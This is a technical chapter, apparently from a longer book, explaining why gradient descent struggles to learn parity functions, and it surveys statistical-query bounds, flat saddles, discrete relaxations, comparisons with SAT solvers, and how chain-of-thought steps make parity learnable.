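Recall that a parity function outputs 1 if a hidden set of input positions holds an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. With three input bits there are eight possible hidden sets, counting the empty one. Suppose the hidden set consists of positions 1 and 3, and a learner guesses positions 1 and 2:

| Input | True parity (1 and 3) | Guess (1 and 2) | Agree? |
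|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The guess agrees with the truth on four of the eight inputs, which is no better than chance. Getting one position right earns no credit, just as getting three digits right earned none on the silent lock.

Any two different parities on any number of bits are uncorrelated over uniformly random inputs. If we write a one as −1 and a zero as +1, a parity is the product of the inputs at its positions, +1 for even and −1 for odd. When we multiply two parities, the positions they share cancel, leaving the parity over the positions that belong to only one of them. Because the parities differ, there is at least one such position, and flipping its bit reverses the sign of the product. This pairs each input whose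 product is +1 with one whose product is −1, so the average product is exactly 0.

### How much of the gradient depends on the target

Take a network with output p(x), a true parity h(x) with values ±1, and the squared loss ½(p − h)² averaged over all inputs. Let gⱼ(x) be the slope of the network's output in its j-th parameter. The slope of the loss in that parameter is then

E[p gⱼ] − E[h gⱼ],

where E denotes the average over random inputs. Only the second term involves the target. It measures how strongly the hidden parity correlates with gⱼ.

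The 2ⁿ parities on n bits are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all of them add up to at most E[gⱼ²]. The average squared correlation is therefore at most E[gⱼ²]/2ⁿ, so a function can correlate well with only a few parities.

Adding this up over the parameters gives a theorem that *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* states for any set H of mutually uncorrelated targets:

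average of ‖∇F_h − (mean gradient over all targets)‖² ≤ G²/|H|.

The average on the left is over the targets h in H, F_h is the loss when h is the target, |H| is the number of targets, and G² bounds the average squared length of the vector of slopes gⱼ. The bound holds for every parameter setting and architecture, and also for common classification losses. A bigger network helps only if G grows enough to offset |H|, which is exponential in n.

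With 30 input bits, |H| is about a billion, and the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most G/32,768. An average over B random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√B, so detecting that part takes on the order of a billion examples. With 48 bits, its typical length is at most about one 17-millionth of G, close to the relative rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

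The same 2017 paper reports an experiment with randomly chosen parities. The network had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity on n bits exactly. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and at about n = 30 the network did no better than chance in a reasonable training time.

The theorem describes the gradient at one point, but the result extends to a whole run. If rounding removes the part of the gradient that depends on the target, the first step is the same for almost every target. The second step then starts from the same point, so it is also the same for almost every target, and so on. As in the needle problem, there is essentially one sequence of steps, and only a few targets can depart from it at each step.

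### Learning from averages alone

The computer scientist Michael Kearns turned this kind of argument into a general theory in 1998. In his model, a learner makes *statistical queries* instead of seeing individual examples. It chooses a function q of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the data to within a tolerance τ. Anyone with examples can answer a query by averaging q over roughly 1/τ² of them, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million examples.

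Parities are hard to learn this way, and Zhao gives a short version of the proof. Any query about a ±1 label splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form label × b(x). The first part has the same average for every target. The average of the second part is the correlation between b and the hidden parity. By Pythagoras again, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with b. For the rest, the oracle can leave out the second part and still answer within the tolerance τ. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² parities out of 2ⁿ, so the learner needs about 2ⁿτ² queries. For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 10²⁴ queries.

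Gradient descent fits this model because every entry of the gradient is an average over the data. If we treat the rounding error as the tolerance, each training step makes one query per parameter. A million steps with a million parameters make 10¹² queries, far fewer than 10²⁴. The same count applies to momentum, adaptive step sizes and any other rule for using the gradients, because these rules change only what the learner does with the answers to its queries.

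### Finding the set from about n examples

None of this makes parity a hard problem. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden set and 0 if it isn't. In 0–1 notation the label is then c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ modulo 2, which means keeping only whether the sum is odd or even. Each example is a linear equation in the unknowns cᵢ. Suppose that in the three-bit problem the learner sees 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0:

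c₁ + c₂ = 1
c₂ + c₃ = 1
c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

Because 1 + 1 = 0 in this arithmetic, adding the first equation to the third cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0 and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the hidden set is positions 1 and 3.

This is Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for simultaneous equations, and it takes about n³ elementary operations. A wrong set disagrees with the true one on half of all inputs, so it survives m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. This lack of correlation makes single examples very informative, although it also prevents averages from revealing the target. With n + 10 examples, the chance that any wrong set survives is below one in a thousand. For 100 bits, 110 examples and about a million operations are enough, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

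Elimination depends on perfect labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sum of 20 equations is wrong 49% of the time, and elimination adds up many more than 20. The best-known algorithm for this noisy problem, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), which Zhao describes as much faster than brute force but still far from polynomial. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that noisy parity is hard.

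### When averages reveal single examples

Training usually computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, and a sufficiently precise average over that batch reveals the examples. If 100 people each hold a 0 or a 1, knowing the average of their numbers to within 0.001 reveals exactly how many hold a 1, but knowing it to within 0.1 does not.

In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed how what gradient descent can learn depends on its batch size and the precision of its gradients. They limited each entry of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1, then rounded it to a multiple of a precision ρ. If the batch size b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual examples, including Gaussian elimination. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², where n is the number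 of inputs, gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. With ten bits of precision and 100 inputs, the first result applies to batches of fewer than 128 examples, and the second starts to apply somewhere above five million. The theory doesn't cover the batch sizes in between.

The "suitable network" is extremely artificial. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, had already built one for batches of a single example. Its starting weights don't depend on the target, but they encode a general-purpose computer, and the training updates write examples into its memory and run a learning algorithm on them. Abbe and Sandon grant that there may be no practical reason to learn this way. But because their construction exists, any theorem that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parities has to restrict the network, the starting weights,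 the precision or the batch size.

They also proved a negative result for gradient descent that computes each gradient over the full data and adds a little random noise. The result depends on the *cross-predictability* of the candidates, which is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random. For parities over k of n positions, this is about one divided by the number of ways to choose the k positions. With polynomial resources, noisy full-batch descent can learn these parities only if k stays fixed as n grows.

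### Ordinary networks and ordinary noise

Statistical-query bounds only partly explain why standard training fails. They show that every learner fails on some parity, and even on most, but they can't show that a learner fails on a particular one. For example, a program that always outputs the parity of all n bits computes that parity correctly without seeing any data. Yet standard networks fail on the all-bits parity in practice.

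Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explained this failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They started from random Gaussian weights, added a little Gaussian noise to each step, and used a loss that is 0 for an uninformative network and −1 for a perfect one. For a fixed hidden set of s positions, the loss very probably stays within e^(−s/18) of 0 unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponential in s. A network with s + 1 hidden units can represent the parity exactly, but training fails because, when the weights point in a random direction, the part of the slope that depends on the parity is exponentially small in s, and the weights drift almost at random. The theorem's constants are loose, so at usual network sizes it applies only to sets of several hundred positions or more, while training in the 2017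 experiment already failed at n = 30.

The other gap concerns noise. Kearns's model allows worst-case errors in the averages, whereas sampling errors in real training come from the data. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, give a simple case in which the model is far too pessimistic. The label copies one of d input bits, and the learner must find which one. About log d examples are enough, and stochastic gradient descent on a suitable two-layer network finds the bit in about log d steps. A version of the query model that returns whole vectors predicts a complexity polynomial in d.

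Barzilai and Shamir proved lower bounds for plain stochastic gradient descent, with one fresh example per step and no added noise. One target is sin(u·x), where u is an unknown direction of length √d and the inputs x are Gaussian. This function is a continuous relative of parity because it oscillates along u, much as a parity flips each time another relevant bit becomes a one. Unless a neuron's weights already line up substantially with u, the average gradient is exponentially small, and the sampling noise is much larger. The weights then move roughly like a random walk, which in d dimensions stays almost perpendicular to any given direction.

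The theorem covers two-layer networks with a correlation-based loss and step sizes of at most 1/d. With high probability, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, even if every neuron is a sine wave and so has exactly the right form. The guarantee covers only about 22,000 steps for d = 1,000 but more than 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000. The theorem doesn't contradict Abbe and Sandon's construction, because it assumes that the gradients keep a reasonable size in every direction, and in their network some of them vanish completely.

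### Progress that the loss doesn't show

If the hidden set is known to contain only k of the n positions, there are far fewer candidates. Three positions out of 30 allow 4,060 sets, compared with about a billion if the size is unknown. The statistical-query bound also drops, from exponential in n to roughly nᵏ.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary training comes close to this limit, even though nothing in the networks favoured small sets of positions. They trained 15 network designs on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 positions among n = 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, although the power was higher for larger n.

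Most training curves showed a long plateau at chance accuracy followed by a sudden drop in error. Despite the plateau, training did not appear to be searching at random for the right set. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million trials no run finished much sooner than the typical one. A run's length depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. Widening the network also stopped helping beyond a point, whereas a wider random search would keep getting faster.

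The gradient has a small but systematic bias towards the hidden positions. In the simplest example from Barak and colleagues, a single ReLU neuron starts with all its weights equal to 1 and receives a vector x of ±1 entries, so it is active when most entries are +1. Up to sign, the slope in weight i is the average of h(x)xᵢ over all vectors, where h is the parity of the k hidden positions and vectors that don't activate the neuron count as 0. Multiplying h by xᵢ removes position i from the parity if it is hidden, leaving k − 1 positions, and otherwise adds it, making k + 1. Whether the neuron is active depends on a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the slope is steeper for the hidden positions.

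With 101 inputs and a hidden pair, the slopes are about 0.04 at the two hidden positions and 0.0004 at the other 99, and a few thousand examples are enough to tell them apart. With four hidden positions, the slopes there fall to about 0.0004, and distinguishing them takes about 10,000 times as many examples. In general, for n inputs and k hidden positions, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1), which is manageable for k = 2 or 3 but far too large for k = 15.

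Repeated steps amplify this bias while the loss barely changes. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that an idealised continuous descent spends almost all of its time before success with an error of at least 49%. They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start does move during the plateau, and that it looks different when the network trains on pure noise. A flat loss curve can therefore come from a run that will succeed soon or from one that has no signal at all, and telling them apart requires looking at the weights.

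### Staircases and leaps

Some discrete targets do have a slope that training can follow. Compare two functions of four hidden ±1 inputs among d:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The second is a plain parity. The first contains the same parity plus smaller ones that lead up to it. A network can detect z₁ alone because z₁ correlates directly with the output. Once it has learned z₁, it needs only one more position to detect z₁z₂, and so on. The first is like the lock in which a correct dial clicks only if all the dials to its left are correct.

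Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved in *The staircase property* (2021) that a layer-by-layer form of stochastic descent learns functions with this structure in polynomial time on a class of regular networks. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended the idea to staircases with taller steps in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). They write the target as a sum of products and order the products to minimize the largest number of new positions that any one product adds to those before it. That minimum is the target's *leap*. The staircase above has leap 1 and the plain parity has leap 4. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has leap 4, because its last product adds four positions to the three already present.

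They conjecture that training on fresh examples takes about d^(L−1) steps for a target with leap L, and about d steps if L is 1. For d = 100, ignoring constants, the staircase would take about 100 steps and the parity about a million. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target was a sum of four products, over the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 positions. Its leap is 5, so the estimate is 10⁸ steps, compared with 10²⁶ for the 14-position parity alone. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before each, as the network learned one group of positions after another.

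Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for some targets with Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. The conjecture excludes rare combinations of coefficients, for which even a staircase can fail. The rates also don't apply to all gradient methods, since Barzilai and Shamir note that small changes such as reusing batches can beat lower bounds of this type. The more dependable practical lesson is that difficulty depends on the largest jump between pieces that each improve the loss. An engineer can sometimes shrink that jump, for instance by adding labels for intermediate steps.

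### No bad local minima, yet exponentially slow

A common explanation for why deep learning works is that the losses of large networks have no bad local minima, so descent can't get stuck. Researchers have proved that some simplified models have no bad local minima, but most of those models include no hard-to-learn targets. For example, *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by one matrix after another, can represent only linear functions. The proofs therefore left open whether a loss without bad local minima can still be hard to descend.

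Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a smooth loss can give no information about the answer. They studied *tree tensor networks*, which pass short lists of numbers up a tree. Each node multiplies the entries of its children's lists in all combinations and outputs sums of these products with trainable weights. The bit 0 can be encoded as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). A node with two children then has eight weights W(a, b, c), one for each combination of two input bits and an output bit. The node computes the parity of its two inputs if W(a, b, c) is 1 when c is the parity of a and b, and 0 otherwise. A tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of n bits.

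Other weights make a node compute AND or OR, or pass on one input and ignore the other. The networks can therefore represent the parity of any subset of positions. By Kearns's theorem, no learner that relies on statistical queries can learn all these parities in polynomially many steps. Such learners include gradient descent on the average loss with limited precision.

Furman and colleagues assume a squared loss averaged over all inputs and a target that the network can represent exactly. They call a setting of the weights *minimum-norm* if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. Doubling one node's weights and halving the next node's, for example, leaves the function unchanged but can increase the sum. Under these assumptions, every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum, with loss zero. An idealised continuous descent that starts at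 a minimum-norm setting stays at minimum-norm settings. Even without the minimum-norm condition, every setting that misses the target has a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, has verified the theorem about local minima.

These results hold for every target the network can represent, including the parities. Local minima therefore can't explain why the parities are hard. Furman and colleagues suggest saddle points instead. They proved that every stationary point short of a global minimum lies where some node uses less than its full capacity, and for the parity of all n bits they examined one such point closely. Every weight there is ½, and the network answers fifty-fifty on every input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most

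C r^(n/2 + 1),

for some constant C. At an ordinary saddle it falls in proportion to r². The parity saddle is so much flatter because the n/2 nodes that read the input bits all have to change before the output correlates with the parity at all. Any gain is limited by a product of n/2 small changes.

To see what this means for speed, take a loss that falls by exactly rᵖ as the distance r from the saddle grows, and let a continuous descent run from r = 0.1 to r = 1. The time is (10^(p−2) − 1)/(p(p − 2)) for p above 2:

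| Saddle | Power p | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1.2 |
| Parity of 8 bits | 5 | 67 |
| Parity of 16 bits | 9 | 160,000 |
| Parity of 32 bits | 17 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Parity of 64 bits | 33 | 10²⁸ |

A theorem shows that gradient descent from a random start avoids saddles where the loss curves downwards in some direction. It does not apply to the parity saddle, where no direction has downward curvature.

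The link between this saddle and the hardness of parities is incomplete. Nobody has shown that descent from a typical start passes near the saddle. The saddle also belongs to one known parity, while Kearns's theorem is about an unknown one. Furman and colleagues therefore present flat saddles as a likely cause. They also give examples in which bad local minima return when the assumptions of their theorem about minima fail. In addition, tree tensor networks are not the networks that people train in practice.

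This one counterexample is enough to show that having no bad local minima doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the answer in reasonable time. Descent can take longer than the age of the universe even when there is a downhill path from every point. To conclude that training will succeed, we also have to show that the slope stays large enough along the way. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition guarantees this where it holds, but it fails at the parity saddle, where the gradient is zero and the loss is still far above its minimum.

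## Can a discrete problem be given a slope?

The usual way to apply gradient methods to a discrete problem is to optimise probabilities instead of bits. Let bit i be 1 with probability pᵢ, independently of the other bits, and let F(p) be the expected score of a random string with these probabilities. The score f exists only for strings of bits, but F changes smoothly as the probabilities change. A continuous problem that stands in for a discrete one is a *relaxation*. The slopes of this one have a simple meaning:

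∂F/∂pᵢ = E[f(x) when xᵢ = 1] − E[f(x) when xᵢ = 0].

The slope for a bit is the average gain from switching it from 0 to 1 while the other bits stay random.

A search over 20 bits can start with each bit having probability ½ of being 1. If the score counts the ones, switching on a bit always adds 1, so the slope is 1 in every coordinate. One gradient step of size ½ moves every probability to 1, which gives the best string. If the score is a needle, equal to 1 for the string of all ones and 0 otherwise, switching on a bit matters only when the other 19 are already ones. This has probability 2⁻¹⁹, so the slope is about 2 in a million. If the score is the parity of all 20 bits, switching on a bit raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the slope is exactly 0.

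| Score on 20 bits | Expected score at ½ | Slope in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | 10 | 1 |
| Needle at all ones | about 0.000001 | about 0.000002 |
| Parity of all bits | 0.5 | 0 |

The relaxation doesn't change the best achievable score. F is linear in each probability separately, so moving one of them to 0 or 1, whichever is better, never lowers F. Doing this for each bit in turn converts any set of probabilities into a string that scores at least as well. But the slopes of F are only averages of differences in f, so the relaxation preserves a slope that the problem already has but cannot create one.

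### Estimating the slope from scores

Computing F exactly can take a million evaluations for 20 bits, so in practice a search estimates the slopes from random strings. One way to do this is REINFORCE, the method from the fifty-step lock, which is also called the *score-function estimator*. It starts from F(p) = Σ P(x) f(x), where P(x) is the probability of string x. Only P depends on the probabilities pᵢ, and the slope of P equals P times the slope of log P. Therefore

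∂F/∂pᵢ = E[f(x) · ∂ log P(x)/∂pᵢ].

The search averages this product over many random strings. With every probability at ½, the slope of log P is 2 if the bit is 1 and −2 if it is 0. The method never differentiates f, so f can be any black box. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the true slope.

The drawback is that the estimates vary widely. When the score counts ones, most strings score around 10, so single estimates are around 20 or −20, although the true slope is 1. Their standard deviation is 20.5, so getting the error down to 0.1 takes about 42,000 strings. Subtracting a constant *baseline* of 10 from every score reduces the standard deviation to 4.4 and the number of strings to 1,900. The average estimate stays the same because the factors 2 and −2 cancel. No baseline helps with the needle, because all but one of the million strings have the same score, and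 measuring the slope takes about as many tries as finding the needle.

*Evolution strategies* apply the same idea to continuous parameters θ. They add random Gaussian noise ε of width σ to the parameters, read the score, and average

f(θ + σε) ε/σ.

This gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of a blurred objective, but a biased estimate of the original slope. The blurred objective's value at θ is the average of f over a cloud of points around θ. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0 and the search is at θ = −1, where the original slope is 0. With σ = 1 the blurred slope is 0.24, which is easy to follow. With σ = 0.1 it is below 10⁻²¹. A wide blur can make distant jumps detectable, but it hides fine detail. In many dimensions, samples from a cloud wide enough to reach a small pit almost never land inside it.

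### Borrowing a slope from the formula

Sometimes the score comes from a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1, and software can differentiate that formula. The *straight-through estimator* computes the score with bits that are exactly 0 or 1, but computes the slope as if each bit xᵢ equaled its probability pᵢ, so a change in pᵢ passes straight through to xᵢ. A single pass gives slopes for all the bits with little noise.

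Straight-through estimates of the slope can be badly biased, because they depend on how the formula behaves near 0 and 1, not just on its values there. For a single bit, the formulas x and 3x² − 2x agree at both 0 and 1. If the bit is 1 with probability p, the expected score is p under either formula, and its slope is 1. But the second formula has a slope of −2 at 0 and 4 at 1. If p is 0.2, the straight-through estimate averages 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8, so training lowers p when it should raise it.

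*Gumbel-softmax* is a relaxation for choices among several options. Each option k has an adjustable number lₖ, and the model should choose it with a probability proportional to e^(lₖ), a rule called softmax. One way to do this exactly is to add a random number gₖ from the Gumbel distribution to each lₖ and take the option with the largest sum. Taking the largest has no useful slope, so the method replaces it with the blend

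softmax((l + g)/τ),

where τ is a *temperature*. If two options have sums of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. A high temperature gives smooth slopes for a blend that may behave unlike any of the real options, which is a form of bias. A low temperature gives nearly real choices, but the slope is close to zero in most draws and very large in a few, so the variance is high.

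*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) used this relaxation to search for programs. Its model trains on examples of many tasks, learning a small vocabulary of operations and a network that executes them. Given a new task, the model proposes a program, then improves it by gradient ascent on how well the program explains that task's examples. The search starts at a high temperature, lowers it gradually, and runs from several starting points to avoid poor local optima. In one test, the model trained on shifting a sequence by one to five places and then had to shift it by six to ten. Its first proposals solved none of the new tasks, and sampling more proposals solved 10%. Across tests that required new combinations of known operations, gradient search did better than the rival neural methods. The slope it follows comes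 partly from the earlier tasks, because they shaped the vocabulary and the executor.

### Rounding back

Rounding one bit at a time does not worsen the expected score F. However, many practical relaxations don't compute F. They feed a blended value such as 0.6 directly into the next calculation, and the rounded solution can then score worse than the relaxed one.

Logic gate networks are an example. Each unit in the finished network is one of the 16 possible gates with two input bits. Training uses a weighted mixture of these gates, and afterwards engineers keep only the gate with the largest weight. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives a case where keeping that gate produces an error. A unit has weight 0.4 on "output A", 0.3 on "output B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the mixture outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B". But "output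 A" has the largest weight, so the finished unit outputs 0 instead of 1 for the input 01.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates several reasons a network can perform poorly after rounding. Training may not have found the best relaxed network, the best relaxed network may do things no discrete network can, or the conversion may have changed the network's behaviour. Even when the conversion preserves behaviour, choosing the heaviest gate in each unit may not give the best discrete network. *Mind the Gap* (2025) addresses the conversion by adding Gumbel noise during training, running the network with a single gate per unit, and using the soft mixture only to calculate slopes. Macfarlane and colleagues avoid rounding by running the final soft program as it is. This does not help someone who needs an ordinary program or circuit, and any test of whether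 such a system meets its specification has to use the rounded version.

### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

An early comparison went badly for gradient descent. Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, set twelve tasks in which the unknown was a small program and the evidence was between 5 and 16 examples of its inputs and outputs. The gradient method gave every unknown choice a probability distribution, passed the distributions through an interpreter, and adjusted them to make the correct outputs more likely. Its competitors included two systems that search by logical deduction, the constraint solver Z3 and the program-synthesis system Sketch. These had four hours for each task. The table shows how many random starts led gradient descent to a solution with its best settings, and how long the others took:

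| Task | Gradient descent | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine that inverts bits | 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine that subtracts one | 25% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Full adder circuit | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Two-bit adder circuit | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |
| "Decrement" program with branches | 5% | none in 4 hours | 559 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 solved eight, and gradient descent solved six. On the full adder, none of 2,400 gradient descent runs succeeded. When Gaunt and colleagues allowed five times as many steps, three runs succeeded.

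A smaller puzzle shows one way gradient descent gets stuck. K bits form a ring, the first bit must be 0, and each bit must equal its neighbours. A solver can go around the ring and deduce that every bit is 0. Without special adjustments, gradient descent found this answer from every random start when K was 4, 53% when K was 8, 14% when K was 16, and none when K was 32.

Gradient descent gets stuck because different parts of the ring settle at different values. Suppose one stretch of bits has settled at 0 and the next at 1, with a single bit at probability ½ between them. Moving that bit towards one neighbour increases its agreement with that neighbour and reduces its agreement with the other by the same amount, so its slope is zero. The settled bits have no slope either. At least 2^((K−1)/2) arrangements are stuck in this way. Adding noise to the gradients and tuning other settings let some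 runs succeed at K = 64, but none at K = 128.

Extra capacity helped gradient descent and slowed the solvers. Gradient descent built a NAND gate in 36% of runs when given two gates and two wires, and in 60% when given a spare gate and wire as well. Gaunt and colleagues concluded that gradient descent was inferior for finding small programs from examples alone. They expected machine learning to do better with richer evidence, such as descriptions in natural language. People now use such descriptions to ask language models for programs.

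### Partial credit from clauses

Later work has given gradients a stronger role in logic problems. The *satisfiability problem*, or SAT, asks for values of yes-or-no variables that make every clause of a formula true. The separate clauses give partial credit, which a test of the whole formula does not. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. If a, b and c now stand for the probabilities of a 1, this happens with probability

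(1 − a)(1 − b)c.

With the variables at ½, the slope in a is −¼, however many other variables the formula has. Adding up all the clauses gives the expected number of failures, which gradient descent can reduce. The descent may still end at an assignment that breaks one clause and that no small change improves. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) identifies another problem in solvers for a richer class of formulas. If every clause's penalty has equal weight, the gradients from complicated clauses can so outweigh those from simpler ones that the search stalls.

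Hybrid systems combine gradients with deduction. *TurboSAT* (2025) runs a gradient search on graphics processors alongside a conventional search on ordinary processors. On problems from the international SAT Competition that have a solution, it was up to 200 times faster than a leading conventional solver. *GaloisSAT* (2026), which also uses graphics processors, reports large gains over the best solvers. By comparison, the 2025 competition winner was only twice as fast as the 2006 winner. These results show that gradients can help discrete search, but deduction is still needed because a gradient search's failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

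Starting close to a solution also helps. *Gradient-Based Program Repair* (2025) translates a faulty program into a differentiable form and corrects it by gradient descent on a measure of its errors. A program with one bug is already mostly correct, unlike a random starting point.

### A haystack small enough for one lifetime

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used learning to give evolution a slope towards a single isolated solution. They simulated organisms with 20 genes, each controlling one connection in the brain. Only one setting of all 20 connections was of any use. A gene could fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave it undecided, with initial probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Each organism had up to 1,000 tries in its lifetime to find the useful setting, and it set its undecided connections at random on each try. The sooner an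 organism succeeded, the more likely it was to become a parent. Its weight in the selection of parents ranged from 1 if it never succeeded to 20 if it was born with the right setting.

For organisms with no wrong genes, the average weights work out as follows:

| Undecided genes | Combinations to search | Average weight as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
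| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Without learning, only an organism with all 20 genes right would have had an advantage, and mating would soon have broken up that combination. With learning, organisms that were partly right also had an advantage, and each further correct gene shortened the search. Wrong genes disappeared from the population of 1,000 and correct ones spread, although no organism passed on what it had learned. Many undecided genes remained, since organisms could quickly learn the last few settings.

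An undecided gene is a bit with probability ½, so this is a biological version of the relaxation at the beginning of the section. In the first generation, a single try is no more likely to succeed than a blind guess, because each connection is right with probability ¼ + ½ × ½ = ½, and all 20 are right with probability 2⁻²⁰. But 1,000 organisms with 1,000 tries each can make a million tries per generation, about one for every possible setting, so the first success comes within a few generations.

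The slope in the table therefore depends on how many combinations are left to search. An organism with ten undecided genes has 1,000 tries to search 1,024 combinations. With 40 genes instead of 20, the same population would make a successful try about once in a million generations. Until then, every organism has the same weight, so selection can't favor any of them.

### A label for every step

Learning an unknown parity from random examples is hard for any learner that relies on averages. Relaxation doesn't help, but adding information to each example does. Suppose the parity depends on 16 unknown positions out of 30, which can be chosen in about 145 million ways. Now suppose each example also includes the parity of the first of these positions, then of the first two, and so on up to all 16. Each running parity depends only on the previous one and one new bit, which has at most 30 candidate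 positions. The learner now has 16 separate problems with at most 480 candidates in total.

Each step also has its own term in the loss, which provides the new slope. A step is the parity of two values, and the gradient over a moderate number of examples can reveal which two. Trainers usually give the model the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, even if it would have got them wrong. This is called *teacher forcing*, and it lets the model learn the tenth step before it has mastered the ninth. In language models, written intermediate steps are called *chain of thought*.

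Several theorems confirm that this works for simplified *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that with teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how the result depends on the feedback. If the model is rewarded for each step that is correct given its own previous step, it again learns the whole chain in one update. If training instead compares the model's own chain with a fixed correct one, without teacher forcing, the model needs one update per step, because feedback on a later step is useless until the earlier ones are right. If only the final answer earns a reward, the gradient is uninformative again.

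The steps also help with inputs outside the training set. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of an idealised learner. For a parity of T bits, the bound grows linearly with T if the learner gets the steps and exponentially if it doesn't. An upper bound can't prove that learning without the steps must fail, but the lower bounds for parity already suggest this.

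Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, give a general rule that splitting a task into stages helps if all the stages together need fewer examples than learning the task directly. Ten stages that each need 30 examples need 300 in total, whereas a direct search that needs 30 times as many examples for each added stage needs 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. If one stage is nearly as hard as the whole task, the total falls much less.

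### Taking the steps away again

Writing out every step slows a model down, so researchers have tried to remove the steps after training on them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved that this can work for parity. Their one-layer transformer first learns with all the running parities, and then training removes them one at a time from the beginning. When the first is removed, the model has already learned which bit to copy for it, so it only has to add one more bit to predict the second directly. Each later phase adds another bit. By the end, the model outputs the parity of all k hidden bits in one step and is correct on every input.

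With d input bits, each phase takes a number of steps proportional to d and about d³ examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The network's design makes the proof considerably easier. It includes a fixed function that turns an even sum into 0 and an odd sum into 1, so the model only has to learn which bits to add.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) shortened the process by arranging the steps as a tree. With 16 hidden bits, the first level holds the parities of eight pairs, and the next levels combine these into four, then two, then the answer. Training starts with every level visible and hides the levels one at a time from the bottom, so it takes four stages instead of fifteen. Their theorem guarantees success with a polynomial number of examples, for a network whose connections between levels follow the tree.

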